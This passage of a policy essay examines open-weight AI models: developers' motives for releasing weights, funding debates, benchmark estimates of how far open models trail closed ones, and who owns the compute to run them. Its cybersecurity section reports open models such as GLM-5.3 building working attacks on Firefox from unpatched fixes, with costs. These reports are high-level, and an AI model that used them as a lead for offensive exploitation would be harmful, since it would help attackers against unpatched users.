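Moonshot's stated reasons for releasing its models are partly principled. *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* (李, 2026) reports the company's view that open weights make advanced AI easier to obtain and give users more control over their data. The article also reports that Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of $31.5 billion and planned another round at $50 billion before going public. Free release helps it raise money. Webster writes that the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 showed other Chinese start-ups how openness could attract investors and talent. Moonshot kept Kimi k1.5 closed in January 2025 but released Kimi K2 openly that July.

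A company that is behind gives up little by publishing its model, because few customers would pay much for exclusive access to a second-rate one. The loss grows as the company catches up.

A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers another reason to release their weights. Webster points out that they struggle to serve their users and train the next model at the same time. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve the users on their own chips, and several foreign hosts supported Kimi K3 on its first day. Lambert adds that developers now write revenue thresholds into their licences, so that large hosts have to negotiate how much of their income to share with the developer. This brings back the royalty that monopolists used to collect from a licensed second supplier. The royalty could help pay for the next model, but the licence also lets the developer decide which large companies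 may compete with it.

American chip controls therefore encourage Chinese developers to publish the models they have, but also make it harder for them to train new ones. If chips became plentiful, a company such as Moonshot could serve more customers itself and would have less reason to let others run its models.

Other companies publish models to sell something else. Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one increases demand for the other, as cheap printers increase demand for ink. Free models help Nvidia sell chips, and Webster suggests that people who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may bring business to Chinese cloud companies. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, but Meta has since begun selling access through its own service.

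Beijing has its own interest in release. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad and may earn the country some goodwill. As Webster notes, they also threaten the high prices charged by American companies, whose government is trying to limit China's supply of chips.

Given these motives, a developer will publish a finished model if its gains elsewhere from publishing, $G$, exceed the profit from keeping the model exclusive, $R$. It will train a model purely to give away only if $G$ exceeds the training cost, $K$. Suppose $G$ is $2 billion, $K$ is $3 billion, and $R$ is $5 billion when the model is new. The developer trains the model and keeps it closed. A year later it has a better model, and $R$ for the old one has fallen to $0.5 billion, so it publishes the old one.

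That is roughly what Meta did with Muse Spark. Under this arrangement, sales of the closed model pay for the open one, so the developer can keep releasing new open models even when training is expensive. But the public always gets a model that the developer no longer needs, and the developer decides when to release it.

### Who would pay for a much more expensive model

In his March 2026 conversation with Ball on Interconnects, Lambert doubted that companies could keep releasing open models for long as complements to the products they sell. He argued that giving away a complement is a sound strategy when a model costs $100 million, but that nobody has ever done it with something that cost a trillion dollars. Apple could match the other technology companies' spending on AI but has chosen not to.

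A trillion dollars is far above current costs, which are in the billions, but the problem starts at much lower costs. A company that earns $100 billion a year from its other products needs free AI to raise those earnings by 0.1% to recover the cost of a $100 million model within a year, and by 10% to recover the cost of a $10 billion model.

Lambert could think of two other sources of money: a billionaire friend, or a consortium of large companies that cannot afford a frontier model alone and would each pay millions for someone else to build an open one. Fifty companies paying $20 million each would raise $1 billion. But each company would get the model whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A consortium could reward its members with early access, but then the model would not reach everyone at once.

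To fund open models, Ball suggested sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds, which together hold trillions of dollars. He mentioned that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers a global consortium inevitable because AI will be too important for any one country to own. Ball has always doubted this and would dislike the result, which he compared to democratic socialism. Lambert worried that the AI would not be very good. A government-owned fund is also an odd sponsor for something meant as insurance against governments. Several rival governments would be safer than one, since they are unlikely to all stop paying at once for the same reason.

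Some public and charitable projects already exist. The Swiss consortium trained Apertus on a public supercomputer and, as Mozilla notes, released the data and training code along with the weights. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle where Lambert worked, had a budget of around $100 million and in 2025 secured $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. These projects publish enough for others to repeat and extend the training, which most companies do not. But Lambert said his own work at Ai2 was "totally falling behind the frontier", and he thought staff turnover and the slow pace of consortium work hurt the Swiss project.

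He still expected more governments to try. He reasoned that a country with a closed model worse than the American ones has little to bargain with, while an open model might at least win it some influence. On this view, governments furthest from the frontier have the most reason to publish their models.

### Ball's objection about investment

Soon after Kimi K3 appeared, Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that open models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the frontier. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), a reply on the competition policy site Truth on the Market, quotes this claim. Ball also predicted that a world dominated by open models would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. The argument benefits his employer, but he did not invent it for OpenAI, since in March, while calling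 open weights an insurance policy, he had already said that a world in which models become commodities would be "really bleak".

Too much open release could reduce the supply of new open models if free models catch up with closed ones too quickly. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 billion on training and then earns $1 billion a month until a free model matches its own. It makes a $1 billion profit if its lead lasts four months but loses $1 billion if the lead lasts only two, so it would not train the model if it expected the shorter lead. Open developers would suffer too, since many of them learn from closed models through distillation.

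Stout answers that free substitutes are little threat if customers keep paying for frontier models. If customers switch, he argues, the better model was not worth its price, and that is ordinary competition. He thinks Ball cannot claim that frontier models are far ahead and valuable while also claiming that open models will destroy the investment in them.

This reply is too quick. In the example, every customer who takes the free model in the third month makes a sensible choice, but together they remove the funding for a next model they might all have wanted. Governments grant patents to address the same problem. How serious it is depends on how much customers will still pay once a free model is available. Stout is more convincing when he adds, following the analyst Ben Thompson, that this amount varies by task.

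Stout's main example is Linux, the free operating system. It does much of what Windows and macOS do, and it became the basis of Android and much cloud computing, while companies made their money on other products around it. Linux is good evidence that businesses will pay for decades to maintain something free that they all depend on, but weaker evidence that they will pay for frontier training. A programmer can improve Linux a little in an afternoon and a company can contribute one part at a time, but a training run needs most of its money before anyone has a model to use. Ball had already made the comparison in March, when he predicted that a model built by a global consortium would give most people a worse experience, as Linux does compared with macOS.

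Events in 2026 do not yet show the slowdown Ball fears. Tunguz (2026), an investor, wrote in July that Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter, a year and a half after DeepSeek's R1 gave closed models strong free competition. After Kimi K3's release, Elon Musk's xAI announced a new training run with the stated aim of beating it. Nobody can observe how much the laboratories would have spent without open rivals, but at least some responded by spending more.

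Ball also attributes Chinese releases partly to a national habit of aggressive exporting. Stout replies that selling below cost to ruin competitors is profitable only if the seller can raise prices afterwards, and a company that has given its weights away can hardly do that. He is right about the published version, which anyone may go on hosting. But the company could still close its next version once its competitors had given up. A customer who relies on continued open releases has reason to worry about this even if the company never planned it.

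### How far the record can guide a forecast

The record covers less than four years and about ten developers, several of which copied one another. It gives fair grounds for expecting that somebody will publish another strong model within the next year, because developers in China, the United States and Europe have different reasons to do so. It is poor evidence that any particular developer will keep releasing models, since Meta has reversed itself twice.

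None of these developers has openly released a model while it held a clear overall lead. Most were trying to catch up, and those with better models kept them closed. The record therefore does not show what a company would do if it had both the best model and enough chips to serve the world, which is the situation people worried about lock-in have in mind.

It is also easy to read too much into short gaps between releases. In October, Lambert asked where Moonshot and Z.ai had been since the summer. Only three months had passed since Kimi K3, which came a year after Kimi K2.

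A firmer forecast of future releases would require a developer to have committed to them in advance. A funder who pays for a model before training begins can secure that commitment by making the model's release a condition of the money. Public funders are well placed to do this, but they have so far offered only a small fraction of what a frontier model costs.

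## Benchmark measurements of the gap between open and closed models

A steady supply of open models protects people only if the models can do the work people need. Researchers usually check this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks given to many models and scored the same way. In 2026, researchers estimated that the best open models were four to ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of that range comes from differences in what they tested and how they calculated the lag.

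### Months and points

Researchers measure the lag in months by taking the best open model available and looking up when a closed model first beat its score. The gap in points is the difference between the best closed score and the best open score on the same day.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, introduced on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, so the gap was about 5 points. Closed models had passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), so the lag was 4.4 months.

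The gap in points and the lag in months can change separately. On 1 September, Epoch's data still showed no higher score for either open or closed models. The gap was still 5 points, a figure that Mozilla also gives, but the lag had grown to 5.9 months because time had passed. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, up from the previous record of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This widened the gap by 5 points but did not change the lag, which depends on when closed models passed the best open model, not on how far ahead they are now.

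Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. Its next estimate, in May 2026, was four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The May estimate compared the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the history of the closed frontier. This increase is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, since the first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months.

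The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points should take nearly seven months, so a lag of four months looks too short. Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model can therefore qualify even if it is probably a little worse. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months.

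Epoch's rule can greatly change a single model's measured lag. GPT-5.4 Pro is only 1.2 points ahead of Kimi K3, well within the uncertainty of both scores. If the rule treats them as level, Kimi K3's lag is measured from the next closed record, set by GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and falls from 4.4 months to 2.8. The conversion is also unreliable because the frontier jumps when laboratories release new models and stays flat in between.

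### Public and private tests

Epoch warns that its estimate of the gap may be too small because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data by accident. Epoch thinks it plausible that open developers tune to public tests more aggressively than closed developers do.

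*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from around spring 2026 by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, measured how long open models take to match closed ones. The team used eight private and nine public benchmarks, which gave about 110 data points. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed each threshold to when the first open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

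Open models were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap on both was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

These lags are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Suppose closed models first scored 40% on a test in January and 50% in May, and an open model passed both scores in September. The threshold method would record lags of eight and four months, while Epoch's would record only the four-month lag. Kimi K2.5 added a lag of about ten months to the data by passing an older threshold, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier when it was released. This way of counting cannot explain why private tests show a longer lag than public ones, because the team used it for both.

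Other flaws might explain part of it. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. Both flaws would make open models look further behind than they are. The data are also limited. By the team's own audit, a single independent tester ran every model under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks, three private and three public. For many thresholds, the team had to judge whether an untested model would have crossed first, and it left most of those judgements to Claude Opus 4.7.

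The private figure is still the better guide for a company that wants to use a model on its own unpublished work. The team suspects, though it calls this speculation, that the gap on real tasks is even larger, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores to attract attention. The lag also exceeded four months on a visual reasoning test in which models study photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, but the test has only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture.

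### Cybersecurity

Governments have measured the gap most carefully in cybersecurity, where it indicates how long defenders have before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

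AISI also gave the models a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was never the best model at hacking. AISI trusts these results less because it has few simulated networks. Its headline estimate of four to seven months combines results from two kinds of test, so the range is not a margin of error around one number. In 2025 its estimate was six to ten months.

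CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". This and AISI's more favorable-sounding result can both be right. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from just before those jumps, so it was only a few months behind but far less capable. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would make the same jumps.

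By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open model at hacking. Epoch placed it six to seven months behind the frontier on a cybersecurity version of its index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. That interval is a little shorter than Epoch's, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting open models as dangerous, and therefore as close to the frontier.

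The measured gap can vary widely from one test to another. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reproduces Z.ai's own figures, in which the open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 at 83.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws. GLM-5.3 trailed both closed models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

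Some abilities also arrive suddenly. In July, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, and it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 such successes (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Three months later, as Bogaart and colleagues describe, Epoch had GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox browser using published security fixes that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each, though Epoch could not get the same result with Chrome. An average lag of a few months is a poor guide to when a particular ability will become available to everyone.

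The measured lag also depends on whether an open model is dated by its announcement or by the release of its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August, saying it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. For anyone who needs a copy of the model, the lag is two weeks longer than it is when measured to the announcement.

### Task length

Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag is based on METR's tests of how long a task a model can complete, and Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction". It also found that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That would be good news for defenders of open release, but the projection conflicts with the growing gap that the WeirdML team found, and growth rates based on a handful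 of models can change a lot with the next release. Measuring the most capable models may also get harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

| Estimate | Open models | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best at each date since January 2023 | Capabilities Index | 3 |
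| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best at each date since January 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | First to cross each threshold | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | First to cross each threshold | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 |
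| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models in METR's data | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Best open models | Furniture photographs | 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 |

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All of these estimates compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. As Epoch AI notes, the leading laboratories do not always release their best models, whether for safety, profit or secrecy. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. The lag behind a laboratory's best model is the measured lag plus the time the laboratory uses the model before releasing it, which outsiders can rarely check. If the measured lag is four months and the laboratory uses the model for three months before release, open models are seven months behind what its staff can use.

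A business choosing between an open and a closed model can ignore unreleased models because it can't buy them. Unreleased models matter much more to people who worry about political lock-in, because a company or government trying to take control would use the best model it had. Governments may also get models before the public does, as Anthropic promised the federal authorities in June.

### What a constant lag means

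Four months is a small difference when progress is slow and a large one when it is fast. If the frontier gains $r$ points a year and open models follow $L$ months behind, the gap in points is

$$g=\frac{rL}{12}$$

Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and by 14 afterwards. The last row of the table shows what would happen if that rate doubled again.

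| Points the frontier gains in a year | Gap with a four-month lag | Lag that would hold the gap at 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 points | 16 months |
| 14 | 4.7 points | 6.9 months |
| 28 | 9.3 points | 3.4 months |

Open developers could therefore stay the same amount of time behind the frontier while their users fall further behind in ability. Even keeping the lag constant takes more effort as the frontier speeds up, because open developers have to speed up just as much. Some do so partly by distilling closed models.

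The same effect appears in task length. If the length of task that the best closed model can do doubles once a year, an open model with a four-month lag can do tasks 79% as long. At Mozilla's rate of one doubling every 5.5 months, that falls to 60%. If the length doubled every two months, it would be 25%, so when closed models could do a week's work unsupervised, open ones could do a little over a day's.

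The newest scores hint that the frontier is advancing faster. On Epoch's trend line, the top score would have been about 168 in mid-November 2026 and would not have reached Fable 5.2's 174 until April 2027, though Bogaart and colleagues note that this is only one data point. Barry's October estimate of the lag predates Fable 5.2, but Kimi K3's score sets an upper limit on the gap in general ability after that release. When Fable 5.2 came out, the best open model was at most about 17 points behind it, and closed models had passed Kimi K3's score eight months earlier. If another open model, perhaps GLM-5.3, was better than Kimi K3, both gaps would be smaller. Epoch had also just changed its scoring method, which moved the scores of strong models by about a point on average.

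If AI-driven research speeds up frontier progress, the laboratories with the best unreleased models would benefit first. The lag between publicly released open and closed models could stay at four months while the difference in ability that matters for political control grew quickly.

### Bargaining power and political resistance

A customer can bargain with a closed supplier if an open model does that customer's work well enough. An average over many benchmarks does not show whether it does. In Mozilla's comparison of individual tests, most of them run by the companies that sell the models, the gap between open and closed models varies widely by task. Kimi K3, an open model, came first in a public ranking for building websites. On professional knowledge work, the closed model Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. In a test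 of finding several facts in a very long text, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. A web design agency could credibly threaten to leave a closed supplier, but a law firm that searches huge case files would have more trouble doing so.

Some people choose an older or weaker model for reasons that capability scores don't measure. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and nobody could roll it back to another version. A programmer commenting on the WeirdML team's analysis sometimes preferred a small Qwen model to Claude Opus 4.6 because the Qwen model needed closer supervision, which helped the programmer keep understanding the code. A lag of four or ten months may not affect whether users like these can do without a closed supplier.

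The published lag is also measured for the best open model, which many people who have a copy cannot run. On the Artificial Analysis index, which also combines many benchmarks, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. Someone resisting a government from a home computer might therefore be a year behind, even if the best open model is only four months behind.

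Benchmarks are even less informative about a political contest, because they measure what a model can do alone, while resistance depends on how an opponent responds and how many people cooperate. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, though they come closer to a real conflict than most tests. AISI also gave every model the same budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, for each attempt. This is fair for comparing models, but opponents in a real contest rarely have equal budgets. AISI estimates that one such attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so a small group could afford a few, while a state with a large data centre could make thousands.

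## Measurements of who holds the compute to run and train models

How many attempts anyone can make depends on their access to chips. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed estimates of who owns the world's AI chips and, separately, of who uses them. The two groups differ, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies, so its own AI laboratory cannot use them.

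### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Meta run cloud businesses that rent chips to others. Google had the most, about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

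Companies rarely publish how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates how many were sold from chip makers' revenue and average prices, then assigns them to buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. According to Epoch's *Methodology*, Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. This limits the error in the combined estimate for those customers, but the split between them is less certain. For Oracle's purchases before 2025, Epoch had little more than one research firm's figure for a single year.

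Epoch AI expresses the total in H100-equivalents, which count each chip as a number of Nvidia H100 processors based on how many 8-bit calculations it can do per second at its peak. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s in *AI Chip Owners*. The unit doesn't account for memory, which often determines whether a chip can run a large model.

The 71% is therefore an estimate built on other estimates and could easily be off by several points. An earlier figure from Epoch AI was about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The share rises in both versions.

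### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) added estimates of how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
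| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates the number of chips from the power by assuming a mix of Nvidia models. Its estimate for Anthropic relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo that guessed at Anthropic's capacity. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because neither company reports how it divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

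The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide if the delay is three months and about 12 million if it is six. On these estimates, the five developers' share of running compute was between 38% and 51%.

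That range reflects only the uncertainty about installation. The share could be as low as 27% if every developer's true figure were at the bottom of its interval, and as high as 73% if every figure were at the top. The errors are unlikely to all run in the same direction, though a mistake in converting power into chips could affect several developers at once. The totals also leave out chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, which might add up to another 5% of world compute.

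Other organisations used roughly half of the world's AI compute. Epoch lists smaller developers, companies serving open models, and groups working on image and video generation, biology, robotics and the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements. A hospital that wanted chips to run or train an open model would have had to outbid some of these users.

These figures are a year old, but they are the latest in Epoch's September release. Contracts signed in 2026 suggest that the leaders now have more compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX develops models too, but it decided that renting some of its chips to a stronger competitor was worth more than using them itself.

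### If the leaders keep growing faster

In May 2026, Epoch worked out what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic kept adding compute faster than everyone else. It gave the pair 20% of the world's compute at the start, the top of its estimate for the end of 2025. It then assumed that their compute would quadruple every year, as OpenAI's had in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled. Their share after $t$ years would be

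$$s(t)=0.20\times\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch rounds to about 80%.

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference. If the two companies' compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would be 43% after five years. If they started with a 15% share and grew fourfold a year, it would be 63%. Epoch calls its illustration naive and doubts that both growth rates can last. Once the leaders have taken over most of the existing supply, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

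OpenAI's plans point to slower growth. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo saying the company planned for 30 gigawatts by 2030. Starting from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, that means 74% more power each year, compared with annual tripling over the previous two years. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, OpenAI's compute would grow by a factor of about 2.3 each year. A company writing to investors has no reason to understate its ambitions, so the memo is fair evidence against compute quadrupling every year for five more years. The world total may also grow more slowly, and the leaders' share depends on how their growth compares with it.

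### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the largest open model when it came out, and engineers have measured how it runs on several kinds of hardware. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of small sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. According to Moonshot's model card, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for any one token. This greatly reduces calculation but doesn't reduce the memory required, because the next token may need any of the 896 experts.

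At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up

$$2.8\times10^{12}\times0.5\text{ bytes}=1.4\text{ terabytes},\qquad \frac{1{,}400\text{ GB}}{80\text{ GB}}=17.5$$

so 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold them, before allowing for the working memory that the model needs for each conversation.

The released file is larger than that. Moonshot published the weights in MXFP4, which stores each parameter in four bits and adds a shared scaling factor for every block of 32. The scaling factors raise the average to 4.25 bits per parameter, or about 1.49 terabytes in all. Moonshot also kept some parts of the model, including its attention layers, in a larger format, according to SemiAnalysis' page on the model. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports that the downloaded files measured 1,561 gigabytes, which would take 20 H100s to hold.

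Hyperstack needed 32 H100 chips to run the model. Its software splits every layer equally among the chips, so the number of chips must divide evenly into both the model's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. Sixteen chips meet that requirement but have too little memory, and 32 is the only larger number that meets it. Hyperstack rented four servers with eight H100s each for $64 an hour and had the model answering questions within an hour, including 32 minutes for the download.

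Kimi K3 ran slowly, at 5.8 tokens a second for one user. Ordinary network cables connected the servers, and H100s cannot calculate directly in MXFP4. The model also reasons before every answer, so a one-sentence introduction took 135 tokens, 109 of them hidden reasoning. Hyperstack says the model's full million-token context window is intact, but its own log shows memory for only about 140,000 tokens, shared among all users.

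Newer chips do much better because they have more memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300s, and that eight of AMD's MI355X chips can also run it. Eight of the slightly older B200s are about 25 gigabytes short of the memory needed, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), so running it on B200s takes sixteen.

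| Hardware | Rental price per hour | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s (Hyperstack, July 2026) | $64 | 5.8 alone, 3.5 with four users |
| 16 B200s (Lambda) | Not given | 9.3 with 32 users |
| 8 B300s (Spheron, November 2026) | $54 | Not given |
| 16 GB300s (vLLM, July 2026) | Not given | 118 alone, 370 with speculative decoding |

*Prices are for capacity that the provider can take back. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together.*

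These differences matter most for agents, which may write a million tokens in one job. That takes two days at 5.8 tokens a second and 45 minutes at 370. Two groups with the same weights could therefore work at very different speeds, even if each ran only one copy.

The minimum, one server with eight B300s, costs about $1,300 a day at Spheron's price, or $472,000 a year. That is still far below the $100,000 a day that Lambert guessed for a somewhat smaller model. Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* recommends 64 or more chips, but that advice is for serving many people efficiently. A dissident cannot pay $472,000 a year, but a hospital with 2,000 staff would pay $236 a year per employee if one server could handle their requests.

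Sharing a cluster among many users greatly lowers the cost per token. On Hyperstack's cluster, a single user would pay about $3,000 per million tokens written. Lambda, another cloud company, ran 32 users' worth of requests at once on 16 B200s and produced 298 tokens a second. At $5.45 per chip-hour, a typical November price for recent chips, that is about $81 per million tokens written, including the processing of four million tokens of input. Moonshot's own service would charge $27 for the same work.

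A company that keeps its chips busy can run the model for much less. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the cost at $0.10 per million tokens on heavily loaded B300s, although this count appears to include tokens the model reads, which cost less to process than tokens it writes. The calculation also implies a price of about $2.20 per chip-hour, a third of what Spheron charged renters. So although open weights let anyone run Kimi K3, a large owner gets more work from each chip and pays less for it than a small user does.

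### Models that fit on one machine

Moonshot's previous generation of models needs less hardware. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* describes a setup of four B200s, half a standard server, that generates about 50 tokens per second per user. Meta's Muse Spark Open can run on two linked desktop computers. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single H100. Renting an H100 cost between $1.49 and $6.98 an hour in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

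The main barrier to using a model that fits on one machine is the price of the machine, which an office or a determined individual can afford. The owner can keep the machine in a locked room and run the model without a cloud account. But such models scored well below the overall leader in Mozilla's comparison, so people who need full control over their model may not be able to use the strongest open one.

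### Renting from the same few owners

Anyone who wants to run Kimi K3 without buying a server has to rent one. The five largest owners, together with China and SpaceXAI, hold about four-fifths of the world's AI compute, and the rest includes chips that companies and governments bought for their own use. Smaller clouds hold some of the rest, but they also rent to the biggest customers. CoreWeave is one of OpenAI's main suppliers, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller clouds to pass on to its own customers. A hospital that switches from OpenAI's service to an open model on Microsoft's cloud may still be paying one of OpenAI's suppliers.

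In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices were up 40%, and listed demand for open models and Anthropic's growth among the causes. In the worked example of hold-up, an open model protected a new customer only while running it cost less than 40. If chips made up the whole running cost, a 40% rise would have increased it from 30 to 42 and removed that protection.

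Since then, prices have risen mainly for the newest chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked posted prices at 75 providers and found that the median for the latest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because more powerful chips joined the group. The median for the H100's generation rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell. Users who can make do with older chips have been much less affected by the shortage, but Kimi K3 runs poorly on older chips.

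The shortage may get worse. *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026 reports an informal estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Higher prices would curb demand if it kept outgrowing supply. Moonshot ran short of compute and had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

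### How control can return through hardware

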